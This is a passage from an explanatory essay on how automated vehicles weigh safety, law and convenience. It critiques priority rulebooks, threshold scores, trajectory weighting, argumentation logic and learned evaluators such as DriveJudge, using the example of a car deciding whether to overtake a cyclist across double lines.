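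In one example, a car cannot stop in time for an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, so the car crosses. A second pair of rulebooks covers passing a stationary vehicle. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the car crosses the lane boundary to leave enough room. If lane keeping ranks higher, the car stays in its lane and passes too close. With a cyclist instead of a stationary vehicle, these two rankings would produce the wide and the close pass.

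Another of their simulations shows how a questionable ranking can lead to a harder collision. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. The car cannot avoid hitting one of them. When the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed. A manufacturer would have an obvious interest in choosing the second rulebook, and this supports the demand that someone else set the ranking.

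### How much is enough

The standard objection to strict rankings is that tiny differences at the top overrule large ones below. If avoiding collisions ranks first and the planner measures risk finely enough, any delay is worth a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk, and the car should never leave the garage. Rulebooks avoid this by giving a rule some tolerance. In the experiment with the stationary vehicle, the violation of the clearance rule is:

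violation = max(0, C₀ − distance to the vehicle)

Once the car is C₀ away, extra distance no longer counts, and lower-ranked rules, such as keeping the route short, can decide the manoeuvre. Under the ranking, the car cannot trade clearance for convenience during the drive, but whoever chooses C₀ has already made that trade by deciding how much clearance is worth the inconvenience.

Censi and colleagues suggest learning C₀ from data so that the car adapts to the local driving culture, and argue that the safety rules at the top of the ranking keep this from doing harm. That may be true for a parked lorry, but the distance to a cyclist itself affects safety. Where drivers habitually pass cyclists at half a metre, a car that learned C₀ from them would treat half a metre as full compliance.

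The nuTonomy cars had about 15 rules for driving in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore, including requirements such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. They considered the order of these groups open to discussion, except that human safety had to come first.

### Minimum thresholds

A threshold method relies mainly on tolerances. Each score must reach a minimum, and a high score elsewhere cannot make up for a low one. In the invented example, a minimum of 0.5 for each score rules out all three manoeuvres, because following scores too low for the passenger, the wide pass for the law, and the close pass for the cyclist.

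No manoeuvre qualifies unless the developers lower at least one minimum. If they lower only the passenger's minimum, to 0.3, following is the only manoeuvre that qualifies. If they instead lower only the law's minimum, to 0.4, just the wide pass qualifies. Lowering every minimum to 0.3 admits all three. Developers who use thresholds therefore need a second method for cases in which no manoeuvre qualifies or several do. The planner could choose the manoeuvre whose lowest score is highest, here the wide pass, but that assumes that 0.4 for the law and 0.3 for the passenger are on the same scale.

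The supervising layer in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* applies thresholds to scores between 0 and 1 for the lawmaker, the cyclist and the driver. Each score stays at 1 within some tolerance and then decays exponentially. The lawmaker's score, for example, is 1 while the car is on its own side of the road and otherwise:

lawmaker's score = e^(−0.2 × metres over the centre line)

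The other scores have the same form and the same constant:

| Score | Stays at 1 while | Then falls by about 18% for each further |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmaker | The car is on its own side | Metre over the centre line |
| Driver | The car has spent less than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist | Second spent that close |
| Cyclist | The car is more than 8 metres away | Metre closer, and each second within 8 metres after the first five |

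When any score drops below 0.7, the layer makes the planner search for a new path. The planner normally gives the far side of the line a high penalty, much as it would an obstacle, but it can temporarily lower that penalty during the new search.

In a simulation with the plain controller, the car followed the cyclist all the way and reached its goal after 35 seconds. By then the driver's score had fallen to about zero. With supervision, the driver's score fell below 0.7 at 11.5 seconds, slightly sooner than the formula implies. The planner found a path across the line, and the car arrived after 18 seconds. The lawmaker's and the cyclist's scores dipped during the pass, and all three scores then returned to 1.

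In this simulation, the thresholds only detected that the driver had waited too long. The car overtook because the planner reduced the penalty for entering forbidden areas. The developers acknowledge that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between values, and that the thresholds do not capture judgements such as whether it is safe to pass on a hilly road.

The thresholds also could not have worked as strict minimums, although the mathematical statement of the problem presents them that way. A car two metres from the cyclist gives her a safety score of about 0.30, and her score is below 0.7 whenever the car is nearer than about 6.2 metres, so hardly any pass on a two-lane road would qualify. The lawmaker is much easier to satisfy, with a score that stays above 0.7 until the car is about 1.8 metres over the line and is still about 0.50 at 3.5 metres, the width of a typical lane.

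### Scoring whole trajectories

In a companion paper, Suryana and colleagues supply the step that the trigger leaves out, a comparison between the available paths. They average each person's score over the whole trajectory and combine the averages F with weights w:

S = B(w) × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

The balance function B is meant to discourage weights that neglect somebody. It equals 1 when all three weights are one third and 0 when any weight is zero.

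The formula was applied to four trajectories with no oncoming traffic: passing the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, and following her. With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and following scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change the choice. The large-gap pass won when the cyclist was given more weight, and following won when the lawmaker was given more.

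It is worrying that a method meant to respect everyone's reasons favours passing a cyclist with minimal clearance. The scoring functions help explain why. When a car is already a metre over the line, moving another metre to the left lowers the lawmaker's score from 0.82 to 0.67. If the cyclist's tolerance is 8 metres, as in the supervision framework, moving from one metre away from her to two raises her safety score only from 0.25 to 0.30. The extra metre therefore lowers the lawmaker's score more than it raises the cyclist's. A scale of 8 metres may suit a car that is following a cyclist, but when a car is passing her, the danger depends mostly on differences of a metre or less.

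Averaging over time also favours a short, intense danger over a long, mild discomfort. If the cyclist's score is 0.3 during a three-second pass and 1 for the rest of a 30-second trajectory, her average is 0.93. If a car stays behind her and her score is 0.5 throughout, her average is 0.5. Suryana notes in the dissertation version that the moments could be combined in other ways. Using the worst moment, as the Munich planner does with risk, would give the three-second pass much more weight.

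The balance function cannot correct any of this. For three people whose ideal weights are one third each, it is:

B = (1 − D / 0.577) × (smallest weight / one third)

Here D is the root-mean-square distance of the weights from one third. If the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, B is about 0.40. Suryana and colleagues report 0.487, which is the result without the division by 0.577. Either way, B depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four trajectories by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. The exception is when somebody's weight is zero, because every trajectory then scores zero and the method cannot rank them.

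That exception matters for the dispute about trading, because someone who thinks the yellow lines exclude the passenger's hurry would give hurry no weight in deciding whether to cross. Under the formula, this counts as neglecting the passenger, and the options are left unranked. But a person can take the passenger's interests seriously, for instance in choosing the route, and still think lateness is the wrong kind of reason to cross the lines.

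### What the scores measure

The thresholds in the supervision framework come from studies of cyclists and drivers, but the developers chose the constant of 0.2, which implicitly sets how distance and waiting time are weighed against each other. A metre over the centre line, a metre closer to the cyclist and a second of extra waiting each cut a score by 18%. Had the developers measured distance in feet and kept the constant, the lawmaker's score would have fallen more than three times as fast. The developers present the constants as adjustable, and Suryana and colleagues list the lack of a principled way to set weights among the limitations of their method. Until there is one, whoever adjusts the numbers is in effect choosing the manoeuvre.

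The lawmaker's score also has a problem, because it treats a legal duty as a wish that the car can partly satisfy. A driver who crosses double lines by one metre breaks the rule just as much as one who crosses by three, though the second may deserve a larger fine. Suryana and colleagues recognize that a police officer may see compliance as all or nothing. In the invented example, that would reduce the lawmaker's score to 0 for both passes. With equal weights, the wide pass would then tie with following at 1.8, and the close pass would fall to 1.2.

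A graded score can also be too strict if it measures only the car's distance from the line. Where Britain's exception for slow cyclists applies, the wide pass should score 1.0 for the law, and even a ranking that puts the law first would then choose it over following the cyclist. The exception depends on the cyclist's speed and the state of the road, which the formula leaves out.

Grading makes more sense as a measure of the danger the law is meant to prevent. A car three metres over the line is in the path of oncoming traffic for longer than a car one metre over. Developers could keep the grade as a safety score and treat legality as a separate yes-or-no question. The car would then no longer have to balance the lawmaker's satisfaction against that of two other parties. That model describes the lawmaker poorly, because a lawmaker makes rules on everybody's behalf.

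The scores for the driver and the cyclist measure satisfaction, which can differ from what is justified. The driver's score falls after ten seconds because people grow impatient, whether or not they need to arrive by a certain time. A cyclist wearing headphones may be content because she doesn't notice a car passing half a metre away, but the pass endangers her as much as it would anyone else. If developers set the cyclist's tolerance according to what cyclists report, vehicles would give less room to those who had grown used to close passes.

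Comfort is different, since being at ease is largely a matter of how one feels. The part of the cyclist's score that counts seconds of close following therefore more plausibly measures a reason than the driver's score does. It supports dropping back at least as strongly as overtaking, because her score recovers as soon as the car is more than 8 metres behind her.

### Structured argument

A planner can also work without scores. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) describes a program that helps designers of autonomous vehicles justify their decisions. The designers enter accepted facts and defeasible norms, which hold unless something defeats them. They link each norm to a legal or ethical principle and rank the principles.

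The program combines facts and norms into arguments. Two arguments conflict if their conclusions cannot both hold. In the standard version, an argument is as strong as the principle behind its last norm, and a weaker argument cannot defeat a stronger one. An attacked argument can still be accepted if another argument defeats the attacker. The program accepts a set of arguments that do not defeat each other and that together defend each member against every outside attack.

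Yu and Lu give the example of a man alone in an autonomous car with his dog. They assume a future law under which a sole passenger has a driver's responsibilities. The norm for drivers then requires him to stay sober, while the norm for passengers permits him to drink. The principle behind the driver's duty ranks higher, so he must stay sober. The program's explanation lists the norms that led to this conclusion and the principle that supports it. Similarly, in a crash, the duty to protect the man cancels the duty to protect the dog, but this does not forbid saving the dog if possible.

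In the cyclist case, designers might rank the protection of life above public order on the road, and public order above convenience. The argument "the passenger is late, so overtake" conflicts with the argument "the lines forbid crossing, so stay back", and the second defeats the first. A second late passenger would not change the result, because the strengths of arguments are not added together. If the cyclist falls in front of the car and the other lane is clear, a new argument based on the protection of life defeats the argument based on the lines. The new fact reverses the conclusion even though the ranking stays the same. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic.

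The explanation is more trustworthy than the text some driving models generate about themselves, because the program derives its conclusion from the norms it lists. But it explains only a design decision, and testing is needed to establish whether the car behaves accordingly.

Structured argument shares the main weakness of strict rankings. Staying behind the cyclist carries a slight risk to life, if only because a driver further back may lose patience. If any risk to life triggered the highest principle, crossing the lines could always be justified. Designers therefore have to write a norm with a limit, such as "cross if a collision is otherwise imminent", and decide what counts as imminent. When the principles leave a conflict open, Yu and Lu also allow designers to settle it by their own preference, so a short list of principles gives the manufacturer more discretion than a long one.

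### Fitting a ranking to people's judgements

If nobody can derive the right order of rules from first principles, developers might infer it from what people approve of. Chang and colleagues collected 19 rules from earlier research. These rules permit more than 10³⁵ orders, so the researchers sorted them into groups and ranked the groups. Their default order puts immediate safety first, then staying on the road and on the correct side of it, then rules that make traffic safer in general, such as keeping a distance from other vehicles.

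They tested the order on 92 traffic scenes for which people had compared pairs of trajectories. Its ranking agreed with the majority in about 81% of the comparisons. A random forest, a statistical model trained on such judgements, reached 82%. The typical individual agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so a ranking had little room to improve without agreeing with the majority more often than the typical individual did.

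Choosing a separate order for each scene raised the agreement to about 86%. Some of this gain was inevitable, since the orders seem to have been scored on the same judgements they were chosen to fit. But one scene suggests that the gain was partly real. Several pedestrians walked close to the car, and the default order favoured swerving to give them room. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had chosen to walk so close. The default rules measured distance but did not account for who was responsible for it.

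How developers define a rule can matter as much as its rank. By default, a car violates the rule about the correct side of the road if any part of it crosses over. Chang and colleagues also tried counting only the position of the car's centre, so that a car straddling yellow lines may comply. With this change, 69 preferences changed and the agreement fell from 81% to 79%.

These results have little bearing on the car behind the cyclist, because the data did not allow Chang and colleagues to include the rules about progress and passenger comfort. They argue that this makes no difference because those rules rank lowest. But defenders of overtaking dispute that avoiding delay or discomfort should always rank below staying on the correct side, and real cars do not always drive as if it did. In one of the paper's examples, a Tesla enters the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Agreement with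 a crowd, like a survey result, is also only evidence of what looks reasonable to observers.

### Holding learned driving systems to rules

Driving systems that learn from examples have no list of rules for developers to reorder. Developers can still score the trajectories these systems produce against rules, to test a system or to reward it during training. A widely used test score, EPDMS, combines measures of collision risk, lane keeping, direction of travel, progress and comfort. It applies the same rules in every scene.

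*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked this score against human judgement. Annotators watched recordings of people driving and labelled 33,577 two-second clips according to whether the behaviour was reasonable in the circumstances. The researchers then measured how often a score ranks a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one. EPDMS did so about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose models that rated the driving directly did no better than EPDMS.

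Their own system reached 79%. A model that processes images and text first decides which rules are relevant to the scene, and ordinary code then measures compliance with those rules. With a relevance g between 0 and 1, a weight w and a compliance score s for each rule, the result is:

score = Σ (g × w × s) / Σ (g × w)

In one clip, a car moves into the opposite lane to get round a construction zone. EPDMS penalizes this heavily, but the new system ignores lane keeping and gives the manoeuvre a perfect 1.00.

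The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed rules, because Sun and colleagues selected clips in which human driving had scored badly on them. They also tested the system only on recorded or proposed trajectories and have not yet used it to train a car. Still, the result is good evidence that a fixed sum misjudges unusual situations. Chang and colleagues found a similar problem with counting violations. In simulations designed to find failures in common traffic, a driving agent trained by trial and error broke at least one rule in 97% of runs, and a conventional planner did so in 77%. When violations were scored by the rank of the rule broken, the two were almost equal.

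The way the new system learns which rules are relevant is more troubling. If annotators judged a clip reasonable but it scored badly on some rule, the training data mark that rule as irrelevant to the scene. This treats a rule that was outweighed as if it had never applied. On the road with the cyclist, once the lane rule is treated as irrelevant, crossing the lines by three metres scores as well as crossing by one, unless another rule penalizes it. If the training data instead recorded that the rule applied but was outweighed, the car would still score better by crossing no further than it had to.
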